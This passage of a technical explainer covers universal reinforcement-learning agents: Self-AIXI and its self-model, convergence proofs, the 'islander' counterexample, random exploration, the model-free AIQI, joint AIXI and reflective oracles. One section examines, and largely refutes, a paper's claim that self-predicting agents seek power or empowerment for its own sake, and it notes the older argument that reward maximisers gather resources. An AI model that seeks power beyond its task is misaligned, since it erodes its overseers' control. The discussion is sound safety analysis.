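These improvements also affect decisions that come earlier in a round. Suppose that from round 3 onwards, the agent can sell its turn for 0.75 before it reaches the buttons, and that it cares only about the current round. With its original self-model, it would have expected only 0.625 from playing, so it would have sold. After two rounds of practice, it expects 0.79, so it plays. AIXI would have played even without the practice, because it would have planned to press green. Self-AIXI makes the same choice without planning.

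### A self-model inside a tree search

Catt and colleagues tried self-prediction on an existing approximation of AIXI. This program learns a model of its environment with context tree weighting, which mixes predictors that look back over different numbers of past symbols. Before each action, it simulates 500 possible futures. The original version picks the later actions in each simulated future at random, while the self-predicting version picks them using a second context tree that has learned from the agent's past actions.

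The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

| Task | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three tasks and made no significant difference in the last two, which are easier. This is probably because random moves seldom reach the goal of a maze, so a search that relies on them can hardly distinguish a good first step from a bad one.

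Each agent ran only once per task, so we can't tell how much of the difference is luck. Both versions also still searched, so the experiment shows that a self-model can make a limited amount of planning more effective, not that it can replace planning. Finally, both versions took about 200 random actions per run, which is an important difference from the theoretical Self-AIXI, which never acts randomly.

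### Why the self-predictor should catch up with AIXI

The main theorem compares AIXI and Self-AIXI on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. In any environment in its class, the expected difference between their values, both measured in the mixture ξ, shrinks to zero. Catt and colleagues compare Self-AIXI with AIXI rather than with the best possible policy because AIXI itself can stop exploring too early and miss that policy.

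The proof starts with the self-model ζ. If ζ includes the agent's real policy among its hypotheses, dominance guarantees that ζ's predictions converge to the agent's real behaviour. This is the usual convergence theorem for Bayesian prediction, applied to actions instead of percepts.

An agent with an accurate self-model can gain little by changing any single action. If some action were clearly better than the predicted behaviour, the agent would take it, and the prediction would be wrong. The one-step gap is how much the agent could gain by choosing its next action freely and then behaving as predicted, so it can't exceed the remaining error in the self-model.

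The next part of the proof goes from a single step to the whole future. If the expected one-step gap stays below β, the expected total gap to AIXI's value is less than

β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where γ is the discount factor (0.9 if each step counts 10% less than the one before) and α is a number that depends on how the agent would behave off its usual path. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0, the total gap is at most ten times the one-step gap. Dominance then carries the result over from the mixture ξ to the true environment μ. The expected gap there can be at most 1/w(μ) times as large, so it shrinks to zero too.

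Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimising under conditions similar to AIXI's, plus a requirement on the self-model. They leave open whether any interesting classes of policies and environments meet all the requirements.

### The two assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem requires the agent's real policy to be among its hypotheses about itself. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to guarantee because the real policy uses ζ, which is a mixture over the same class that has to contain the policy. Catt and colleagues assume such a class without constructing one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs one using a reflective oracle.

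The number α comes from the other assumption, that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall at a given history is AIXI's value from there onwards minus the value of the agent's predicted behaviour. On average, the largest expected shortfall that any next action would lead to may be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent actually takes, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ (about 1.11 when γ = 0.9). Roughly, the agent's predicted behaviour must not be much worse after actions it avoids than after actions it takes.

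Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition essentially assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove, and illustrates this with an example from the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. An agent lives on one island and would prefer to live on another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

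Suppose the home island gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the other island gives 1, and a drowned agent gets nothing. With γ = 0.9, staying at home forever is worth 5. The jump itself earns no reward, and swimming afterwards is worth 10, so jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9. AIXI therefore jumps. But if Self-AIXI's self-model gives swimming a probability of 0.4, Self-AIXI values the jump at 0.4 · 9 = 3.6 and stays at home.

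If Self-AIXI were in the water, it would swim, because swimming would then be the better action. But it never jumps, so its self-model gets no evidence about what it does in the water. The self-model correctly predicts at every step that the agent will stay, and the one-step gap is zero, yet the agent gets 5 when it could get 9. The agent at the button machine would have had the same problem if it could have sold its turn from the first round.

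The islander is not sensible off-policy. At home, its shortfall is 9 − 5 = 4. In the water, the best value is 10 and the predicted value is 4, so the shortfall is 6, which is 1.5 times as large and above the limit of 1.11. The agent stays at home whenever the probability of swimming is below 5/9, and the shortfall in the water is then always more than 1.11 times the shortfall at home. So in this example, assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy amounts to assuming that it doesn't get stuck, as Wyeth objects.

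The outcome can also depend on whether the agent, when it evaluates a jump, first updates its self-model as if it had already jumped. Suppose its "swimmer" hypothesis has weight 0.4 and assigns probability 0.2 to jumping, while its "sinker" hypothesis assigns probability 0.1. The update then raises the weight of "swimmer" to 0.57, which is enough to make the agent jump. One formula in the original definition leaves this update out, but Wyeth and colleagues conclude from the rest of the work that Catt and colleagues probably intended it. The update doesn't change the weights if both hypotheses assign the same probability to jumping.

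### Trusting oneself

Making the islander plan ahead, as AIXI does, would remove its doubts, but an agent is sometimes right to doubt itself. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

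Wyeth tried to show that such an agent needs only a reasonable amount of self-trust, but has since marked the proposed theorem as broken. It concerned an agent in a deterministic environment that gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the truth about both the environment and its own policy. If δ was small enough, the agent's policy was supposed to be nearly optimal.

The proof treats the agent's expected value as the result of choosing the best action now and at every later step. This requires the agent's estimates to be accurate even for actions it never takes, and those estimates can be too low. Suppose the islander is 99% sure of its real policy, which is to stay at home but swim if it is ever in the water. That policy never jumps, so when the islander evaluates a jump by updating on it, it rules out the correct hypothesis. The other 1% of its beliefs then determines the prediction.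 If that 1% consists of policies that jump and sink, the islander stays at home, as it was 99% sure it would. Wyeth thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might make the result hold, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### A small rate of random action

Kim and Lee repair the convergence proof by changing the agent. At each step, with a small probability τ, their version of Self-AIXI picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q, as before. With τ = 0.01 and two actions, the islander jumps by chance about once in 200 steps. Once in the water, it almost always swims, and its self-model learns from this. If it comes to another strait, it will be more willing to jump on purpose.

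The new proof doesn't need the agent to be sensible off-policy. It measures the total gap against the best possible policy in the true environment, and starts from an inequality that holds for every policy:

total gap now ≤ one-step gap now + γ · (expected total gap after the next step).

The next step here is the action after which the optimal policy would gain most over the agent's policy, rather than the agent's own choice. We can apply the same inequality to the total gap on the right, and repeat this L times. The total gap is then at most the sum of the discounted one-step gaps along this path, plus a remainder of γ^L. With γ = 0.9 and L = 39, the remainder is less than 0.02. We now only have to show that the one-step gaps along the path are small.

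The path may be one the agent would never choose, such as jumping and then swimming. But because of the random actions, the islander takes each action on the path with probability at least 0.005, and both with probability at least 0.005², or 1 in 40,000. An error in predicting this path therefore adds at least 1/40,000 of its size to the agent's average prediction error. As the average error shrinks to zero, the error on the path must too. The agent's on-policy guarantee thus covers every short path, including those it would otherwise avoid.

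Kim and Lee conclude that, in every environment in its class, this agent eventually comes within ε of the best possible value and stays there. We can make ε as small as we like by choosing a small enough τ. The proof still requires a grain of truth, but no other special assumption. AIXI has no such guarantee, because no deterministic agent can keep its gap from the best possible value below 1/4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in all computable environments. The agent's advantage over AIXI comes from its random actions rather than from self-prediction.

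In some environments, a random action can kill the agent. The rate τ never falls, so the islander keeps picking "sink" with probability 0.005 whenever it is in the water, long after it has learned what sinking does. If it has to swim every day, it survives 100 swims with probability 0.61 and 1,000 swims with probability 0.007. AIXI would never sink on purpose if it knew the consequences. If τ were ten times smaller, the islander would survive about ten times as many swims but take ten times as long to make its first jump. We could exclude known fatal actions from the random choice, but the proof relies on every action having some chance of being picked.

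The guarantee holds even if the agent drowns, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position.

### AIQI, an agent without a world model

Self-AIXI estimates the value of an action by combining a model of the environment with a model of itself. Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which uses neither model and directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. Much of practical reinforcement learning is "model-free" in this sense, but AIQI is the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

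AIQI predicts the return, which here means the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. A Bayesian mixture over return-predictors gives a probability for each possible return after the current history and a given action. At each step, AIQI does the following:

- It calculates the average predicted return for every action.
- With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest average. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
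- It receives a percept and adds the action and percept to the history.

The agent doesn't know the return of an action until H steps later, so AIQI uses N separate mixtures in rotation, where N is at least H. For example, if H is 3 and N is 5, the mixture for step 11 has learned from the returns of steps 1 and 6. The return of step 6 consists of the rewards from steps 6, 7 and 8, so the agent knows it by step 11.

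Kim and Lee prove that AIQI also eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, and state which settings are sufficient. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, these are τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. If several AIQI agents play against one another, each agent's policy eventually becomes nearly the best response to the others.

AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its class of return-predictors must contain the correct one. This requirement is circular because the returns depend on AIQI's future behaviour, which depends on its return-predictors. Reflective oracles again provide a solution.

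The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long AIQI needs to learn. With the settings above and two actions, the proof applies only once the agent's prediction error has fallen below about 10^(−129). A real agent might do well long before that.

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI against the approximation of AIXI that Catt and colleagues had used, with eight runs on each of three tasks. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and the 4×4 grid. AIQI did better on all three with the same computing time, because it needs no simulations and decides much faster. To keep running times manageable, Kim and Lee cut the AIXI program's simulations on the grid to 40 per step, and they note that the program can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The comparison therefore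 shows that AIQI is efficient, but it doesn't show that AIQI ends up with a better policy.

### Learning from someone else's games

AIQI's simplicity is a disadvantage when its data come from another policy. Kim and Lee prove this with a game. In a version with ten buttons and three presses per round, pressing button 1 all three times earns a reward of 1, starting with any other button earns 0.3, and starting with button 1 but pressing a different button later earns 0.

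Suppose AIQI first learns from the games of a player who completes the sequence only 15% of the time after starting with button 1. The average payout is 0.15 after starting with button 1 and 0.3 after any other start. AIQI learns both numbers correctly, so it starts with another button and earns about 0.3 per round when it could earn 1. It makes the same mistake as the model that opened with a heart because the players in its training data rarely followed a diamond with two more.

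AIXI would do better with the same records. Whether a sequence of button presses leads to reward doesn't depend on who pressed the buttons, so AIXI would learn which sequences do and then plan the best one. Its environment model describes only how the world responds to actions, whereas a predicted return also depends on what the earlier player did. AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that AIQI produces itself.

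Richens, Abel and colleagues proved earlier that general agents contain world models. Their theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals, so AIQI, which learns to maximise a single reward, does not contradict it.

### Does self-prediction make an agent seek power?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that Self-AIXI maximises a version of empowerment, which is the number of bits of influence an agent's actions can have on what happens next. An agent in a room with four unlocked doors that lead to different places has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent in a locked cell has none. This bears on safety because, they argue, universal agents would then seek power for its own sake and not only as a means to reward.

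Their argument depends on a term that the original Self-AIXI doesn't contain. They replace the value of each action with

Q(h, a) − λ · ln( π\*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) ),

where π\* is the optimal policy and λ determines how much the new term counts. Setting λ to zero gives the original agent. With any other λ, the agent can't calculate the term unless it already knows the optimal policy, in which case it has nothing left to learn. The sign of λ is also inconsistent, since Hayashi and Takahashi define it as positive but later describe it as negative. If λ is positive, the formula penalises exactly those actions that the optimal policy favours more than the self-model does, and so pushes the agent away from the optimum.

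The central equation has a more basic problem. In simplified form, it is

variational empowerment = empowerment − (relative entropy between π\* and ζ).

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that the relative entropy falls to zero as the self-model approaches the optimal policy, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. But variational empowerment is an estimate whose maximum is the empowerment the agent already has, so a better self-model makes the estimate more accurate without giving the agent more options. If sitting in the locked cell earns the highest reward, Self-AIXI can learn to predict perfectly that it will sit there, and its empowerment will still be 0 bits.

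Even the fall to zero doesn't follow from the theorem of Catt and colleagues, which shows that the agents' values converge. Two policies can have the same value and choose different actions. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments that might support the link. An agent that maximises reward may still gather resources and keep its options open because they are useful for many goals, but that argument is older and doesn't depend on whether the agent predicts itself.

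## Can one Solomonoff predictor cover both percepts and the agent's own actions?

Self-AIXI keeps one mixture for its environment and another for itself. A more direct design uses a single mixture by writing the whole history as one sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and letting ordinary Solomonoff induction predict every symbol, actions and percepts alike. The agent's behaviour is then one more regularity in the data, which seems fitting for a machine that is part of the world it acts in. Wyeth now thinks this design makes for a worse theory of intelligence, though he recalls being convinced that it was a brilliant solution when he began working with Hutter.

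### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans as AIXI does, but it takes the probability of each percept from Solomonoff's predictor M, applied to the whole sequence:

M(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) = M(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) / M(a₁e₁…aₜ).

Each hypothesis ν on M's list now predicts actions as well as percepts. When joint AIXI considers an action aₜ, the weight of ν is proportional to

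w(ν) · ν(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(a₂ | a₁e₁) · … · ν(aₜ | a₁e₁…eₜ₋₁).

AIXI updates the weights of its hypotheses only on percepts. Joint AIXI also updates them on actions, so even an action the agent is only considering raises the weight of every hypothesis that predicted it well.

Suppose the agent has one choice left. The left button always gives a reward of 0.6. Under hypothesis X, the agent presses right with probability 0.9 and the right button gives 0.8. Under hypothesis Y, the agent presses right with probability 0.1 and the right button gives 0.2. Both hypotheses have weight 1/2. AIXI ignores the hypotheses' predictions about its own actions, so it values the right button at 0.5 and presses left. For joint AIXI, pressing right would raise the weight of X to 0.9, so it values the right button at 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74 and presses it.

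Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning can be rational. A more basic problem with Joint AIXI is that its predictor may never learn how the environment responds.

### An environment that copies

In Wyeth and Hutter's simple example, the agent presses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. A history might begin 11 00 11 11 00.

AIXI's mixture is certain to learn this. By dominance, the product of the probabilities the mixture assigns to the actual rewards never drops below the copying rule's starting weight, whatever the agent presses.

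Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI has no such lower bound, because the product falls to zero for some sequences of presses. On these sequences, M's probability for the copied digit is infinitely often below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

M's list includes the hypothesis "the agent tosses a coin for each press, and the environment copies it", which is never wrong about a reward but gives each press a probability of only 1/2. A rival that predicts the presses better gains weight relative to it at every step, and can outweigh it even if the rival is wrong about the rewards.

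We can test this diagnosis with a hybrid that Wyeth and Hutter describe. It removes the action predictions from each hypothesis before mixing, so only percepts change the weights. The hybrid dominates AIXI's mixture, so it must learn the copying rule for every sequence of presses.

### How M comes to expect an ending

The proof comes from earlier work on prediction. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) considered classification, where a learner sees an image, predicts its label, sees the label, and moves on to the next image. A simple program may be able to compute the labels from the images even if no program could generate the images. The paper shows that M can fail to learn to predict the labels even if each "label" is a copy of the bit before it.

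M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one, because some programs print a few symbols and then stop or run forever without printing more. The missing probability is, in effect, the probability that the sequence ends here. It shrinks to zero in a computable sequence, but Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which it repeatedly rises again.

The construction starts with a number n and an empty string z, then runs a program that approximates M from below. Whenever the approximation for either one-bit continuation of z exceeds 2^(−n), it adds the other bit to z. Each addition excludes more than 2^(−n) of the probability, so there are fewer than 2^n additions. Once z stops growing, both continuations have a probability of at most 2^(−n).

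The string z itself is much more probable, because a short program can carry out this construction given only n. The program prints z and then runs forever, checking for a threshold crossing that never occurs. For n = 20, about nine bits are enough to specify n. Ignoring constants, z therefore has a probability of at least about 1/400, while its two continuations together have at most 2/1,048,576. After z, M assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the sequence being over.

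Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together, choosing each to suit the ones before it, to get an infinite sequence in which this happens infinitely often. They then write every bit twice, so that the sequence obeys the copying rule. For each program that stops after a certain bit of the original sequence, there is now a slightly longer program that stops between that bit and its copy. At infinitely many of the copies, M therefore still assigns a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending.

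The wrong bit gets hardly any of the missing probability. Lattimore and colleagues note that the correct bit's probability always stays above some fixed positive value and, from some point on, always exceeds the wrong bit's. A forecaster who only has to name the next bit would therefore do fine. But an agent that plans with M also uses the sizes of the probabilities, and the missing probability adds no reward to any plan, as if the agent might be about to die.

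The proof uses presses chosen to make M fail, but joint AIXI chooses its own presses, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. There is some reason for optimism in the copying environment, because pressing 1 earns a reward and pressing 0 doesn't. If the agent settles on pressing 1 forever, the history is computable and M learns to predict it. M can fail only if the presses never settle into a computable pattern.

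### What normalising repairs

A simple fix is to rescale, at every step, M's probabilities for the two possible next bits so that they add up to one. If M assigns 0.30 to the correct bit, 0.01 to the wrong bit and 0.69 to the sequence ending, the normalised probabilities of the two bits are 0.97 and 0.03.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor learns every computable partial rule, which is a program that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the program makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct, the normalised probability of the predicted bit converges to 1, even if the other bits are arbitrary.

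The proof takes all the programs whose output breaks the rule and cuts each output off at its first violation, so each program prints one finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, programs that print exactly the string so far and then stop make up a vanishing share of M's probability for that string. Changing the string's last bit changes their total probability by at most a constant factor, so the wrong bit's share of the probability also vanishes.

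Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to agents. If joint AIXI uses the normalised predictor, it learns to predict the percepts of any computable deterministic environment that never stops producing them, whatever actions it takes. But the theorem gives no rate of learning, and it doesn't cover random environments. Suppose button 1 gives a reward with probability 0.7. If the presses follow no computable pattern, nobody knows whether the normalised predictor's probability for that reward will converge to 0.7. Lattimore and colleagues left this question open, and Wyeth and Hutter think the answer is probably no.

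### An agent outside its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter treat the presses as if an adversary chose them because they can't safely assume anything better. M's list contains the processes whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Joint AIXI isn't on the list because it bases its choices on M's next-symbol probabilities, which are harder to compute than the probabilities of the listed processes. M therefore has no grain of truth about the agent whose actions it has to predict. AIXI avoids this problem because it never predicts its own actions, so only its environment has to be on the list.

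Adding more powerful hypotheses doesn't solve this by itself. If we give all programs access to an oracle that can compute M's predictions, the set of hypotheses grows, and Kusum notes that none of these programs can compute the best predictor for the larger set. Otherwise, one of them could always output the bit that the predictor considered less likely.

### A device that may toss a coin

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "After history x, does program T output 1 with a probability greater than p?" T may consult the same oracle, even about itself. For each program and history, there is a number q such that the oracle

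- answers yes if p is below q,
- answers no if p is above q,
- may answer at random if p equals q.

If T always produces an output, q is its true probability of outputting 1. But suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs, so q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and no probability is left for an ending.

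A program can query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. The oracle must therefore answer at random, which it may do only if the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2. This requires the oracle to answer yes with probability 1/2. If the query had used 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.3.

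A program can still find q by binary search despite this randomness. If one of the questions is about q itself, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves q at the edge of the remaining interval.

The first proof showed only that such oracles exist. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that one of them is limit computable, as M's predictions are, and Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to alphabets of more than two symbols. Wyeth and Hutter point out that agents built on the oracle therefore have a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI, even though these agents consider more hypotheses.

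It still doesn't show how to build a machine with limited time, because no one knows how fast a program's guesses about the oracle settle. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limits on computation. An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need a calculator or a scratchpad, so we learn little from studying it about when a real agent should use one.

### How the agent gets onto its own list

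A program with access to a reflective oracle can use binary search to estimate the predictions of every program that uses the oracle, average them with Solomonoff-style weights, and update the weights by Bayes' rule. This predictor also uses the oracle, so it is now one of its own hypotheses.

The agent also has to choose between actions, say 1 and 0, with values V₁ and V₀ between 0 and 1. It can estimate each value as closely as it likes, but if the two are equal, it can never confirm this by estimating and could go on calculating forever. Instead, it can write a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + V₁ − V₀) and ask the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if no. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is fine.

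The agent is therefore an oracle program too, and so is its combination with any computable environment, as Meulemans and colleagues prove for agents that predict actions and percepts jointly. The predictor then has a grain of truth, and its forecasts of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs.

The same construction works for agents that predict one another. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. If each player simulates the other, the simulations never end, because each contains the other. With a reflective oracle, each player can instead ask the oracle about the other's program without running it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the players know the game and care almost only about the current round, they end up showing each side about half of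 the time.

Wyeth and colleagues also prove that agents using Thompson sampling learn to play nearly the best responses to one another in any computable game, even if they don't initially know that other players exist. The result requires all the players to share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people or unrelated machines, but sensible for an agent that only predicts itself.

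### What the oracle does for Self-AIXI

Wyeth and colleagues give two versions of their proof that a reflective oracle can supply the grain of truth that Self-AIXI needs. In the first, only the policies use the oracle. The environment mixture's probabilities must then be computable to any chosen accuracy, and no program can list all such environments, so the mixture can't simply cover them all. In the second, the environments use the oracle too, which makes a complete list possible.

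Neither version addresses the other assumption behind Self-AIXI's convergence, that the agent is sensible off-policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail for an ordinary Solomonoff prior, contrary to a conjecture by Catt and colleagues. Their result covers agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on their self-model, as Self-AIXI does after one step. However many steps the agent plans, there is a universal computer and a computable environment for which it never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs. The proof uses a dogmatic prior, like those that deter AIXI from leaving a protected policy, and it holds with any oracle or none.

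This result shows that a grain of truth isn't enough, but it depends on an unfavourable choice of universal computer, so it doesn't establish that Self-AIXI usually fails. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents avoid the problem if they plan further and further ahead as time passes, though this brings back much of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to replace.

### An oracle for the predictor itself

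A reflective oracle has some freedom in how it treats programs that may run forever. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever may contribute anything from 0.5 to 0.8 to the mixture's forecast of a 1, and the choice has nothing to do with simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this does no serious harm if the true environment always produces an output, but they propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative closer to Solomonoff's original idea.

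The oracle for this inductor answers only questions about the predictor, such as "After history x, is the predicted probability of a 1 greater than p?" The predictor is in turn a mixture over programs that can query the oracle, so the definition is circular. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent solution exists for every suitable prior, but they don't know whether there is only one.

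| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | any program | the predictor itself |
| Probability lost to endless programs | goes to 0 or 1, as the oracle decides | stays missing |
| Priors | can differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| Questions per output bit | no limit | a limit set before the first question |
| Planning | can be exact and without a horizon | finite and approximate |

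Because of the limit on questions, an agent cannot compute the exact value of an endless plan, but it can plan over a horizon that grows with time, with an error that shrinks. Meulemans and colleagues prove that each such agent's hypotheses include the agent itself, and that groups of these agents eventually act almost optimally according to beliefs that their experience no longer contradicts. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes.

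### One mixture or two

With a reflective oracle, it matters little whether an agent has one joint mixture ξ or two separate mixtures, ψ over environments and ζ over policies. Wyeth compares the probabilities these mixtures give to any history.

An oracle program can generate a whole history by drawing actions from ζ and percepts from ψ. This program is one of the hypotheses in ξ, so ξ assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ψ and ζ jointly assign to it.

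The converse also holds. The percept predictions of ξ form an environment that an oracle program can compute, so this environment has some weight w in ψ. The action predictions of ξ form a policy, which has some weight ω in ζ. Multiplying the two gives

ψ(percepts | actions) · ζ(actions | percepts) ≥ w · ω · ξ(history).

If w and ω are both 1/1,000, the joint mixture gives any history at most a million times the probability that the separate mixtures give it. Its total advantage is therefore at most about 20 bits, however long the history.

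This equivalence is unproven for ordinary Solomonoff induction, and the copying environment shows that the joint predictor doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture. The argument depends on the oracle because ψ and ζ must be able to contain ξ's predictions as a hypothesis.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links agents to their environments, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. Suppose the agent and another player both run the same 1,000-bit program. Describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits, but describing them together takes only slightly more than 1,000, so the joint prior gives this pair about 2^1000 times as much weight as the product of two separate priors would. This doesn't contradict Wyeth's result, because it concerns the weight of one pair of hypotheses, whereas Wyeth compares whole mixtures. The environment mixture ψ also contains the percept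 predictions of ξ, which already reflect the similarity between the players, so an agent with separate mixtures can still learn about the similarity after a limited number of extra errors.

### Rules that cover only part of the sequence

With a reflective oracle, the agent's actions no longer have to come from outside the predictor's list of hypotheses. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor can learn how the environment responds even if the actions do come from outside that list.

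Kusum considers incomplete models, which restrict some of the probabilities in a sequence and leave the rest open. After each history, a program gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the model leaves the probability open, the limits are 0 and 1. In the copying environment, for example, both limits equal the last press when the next bit is a reward, and the presses are unrestricted.

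The theorem applies to every process that respects the limits, computable or not. Let d be the distance between the predictor's probability and the permitted range, which is zero if the probability is inside it. The expected sum of d² over all steps is at most

½ · ln 2 · (K + C),

where K is the length of the shortest description of the limits and C is a constant. Solomonoff's bound has the same form, but there K has to describe the entire process, whereas here the unrestricted bits can be as complicated as we like. For a rule of 1,000 bits, and ignoring the constant, we can expect the predictor to miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 at most about 35,000 times.

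To prove this, Kusum constructs a rival that copies the reflective predictor's forecast when it is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest permitted value. The two forecasts are identical wherever the rule sets no limits, so the unrestricted bits can't give either predictor an advantage. An oracle program can compute the rival, so the rival is on the reflective predictor's list, and dominance limits how much it can outperform that predictor. The argument fails for the ordinary predictor M because the rival would have to compute M's forecasts, which no program on M's list can do.

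The reflective predictor therefore learns the copying rule for every sequence of presses, without normalisation. It also learns random rules. If button 1 gives a reward with probability 0.7 and button 0 with probability 0.2, its forecasts converge to these probabilities for each button the agent keeps pressing. This answers Lattimore and colleagues' question for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary predictor.

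The presses can follow any pattern, but they can't depend on hidden knowledge of the outcome. If an expert knows where the prizes are and opens only boxes that contain one, a rule that gives the prize a probability of 1/2 is false for that sequence, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every infinite sequence, whether or not the sequence follows a rule. Calibrated means that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, if it keeps giving forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of 1s in those cases eventually comes as close as we like to that range. The share is weighted so that forecasts near the edges of the range count for less.

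### Actions the agent never takes

All these guarantees are on-policy. If the agent never presses button 0, Kusum's bound doesn't cover the forecast for button 0, because the rule is never tested there. The same is true for the islander who would swim but never jumps. A reflective oracle can put the islander's real policy among the hypotheses, but it can't provide evidence about what happens in the water.

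The reflective predictor gives a forecast for every possible action, though the forecast can be badly wrong. It never assigns probability zero to a finite history, so conditioning on an action the agent is almost sure not to take doesn't lead to a division by zero.

Wyeth describes one case in which the predictor does learn the value of every action. Radiation or some other fault sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with another, so that every action has at least a fixed chance of occurring at each step. If oracle programs can compute the environment, the policy and the fault, the agent's estimates for all actions converge to the true values, and it eventually chooses a nearly optimal action. Wyeth admits that the assumed faults make the agent explore without choosing to. They have the same effect as the random actions in Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, and carry the same danger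 if one of the actions is fatal.

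## Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence about the world?

Researchers who build agents out of predictors disagree about whether an agent should treat its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues hold that an agent must treat its actions as interventions when it updates its beliefs, so that it learns only from their effects. They see a parallel in the brain, which sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command so that it doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

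Meulemans and colleagues condition on actions instead. Their embedded Bayesian agents consider whole universes, each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. On this view, a decision is an event inside the universe like any other, so the agent can't intervene from outside. They also have two practical reasons for conditioning. It lets similar agents cooperate where intervening doesn't, and today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities but don't easily allow interventions.

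### Three rules for a sequence of decisions

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent whose model of the world includes a hidden state s. This state may influence both the percepts and the agent's own actions. The agent plans backwards from the end of its life, as AIXI does, but it needs a probability for the next percept e after the history h and a possible action a. There are three ways to calculate it (the sums run over all states s):

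- Causal: P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a).
- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a) · P(e | s, h, a).
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π), where the agent also counts it as evidence that it will follow the policy π from then on.

A causal agent does not update its belief about the hidden state s when it considers an action. An action-evidential agent updates that belief as if it had observed itself taking the action, and a policy-evidential agent updates it on its whole plan. A causal version of the policy rule would add nothing to the causal rule for actions, because interventions carry no evidence about s.

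This causal rule intervenes only on the action under consideration. All three rules treat past actions, which are part of the history h, as evidence. A causal agent of this kind would therefore still have the same delusion as the imitator in the five-armed bandit example, which treated its own earlier pulls as an expert's. Ortega and colleagues intervene on past actions too.

### Where the rules differ

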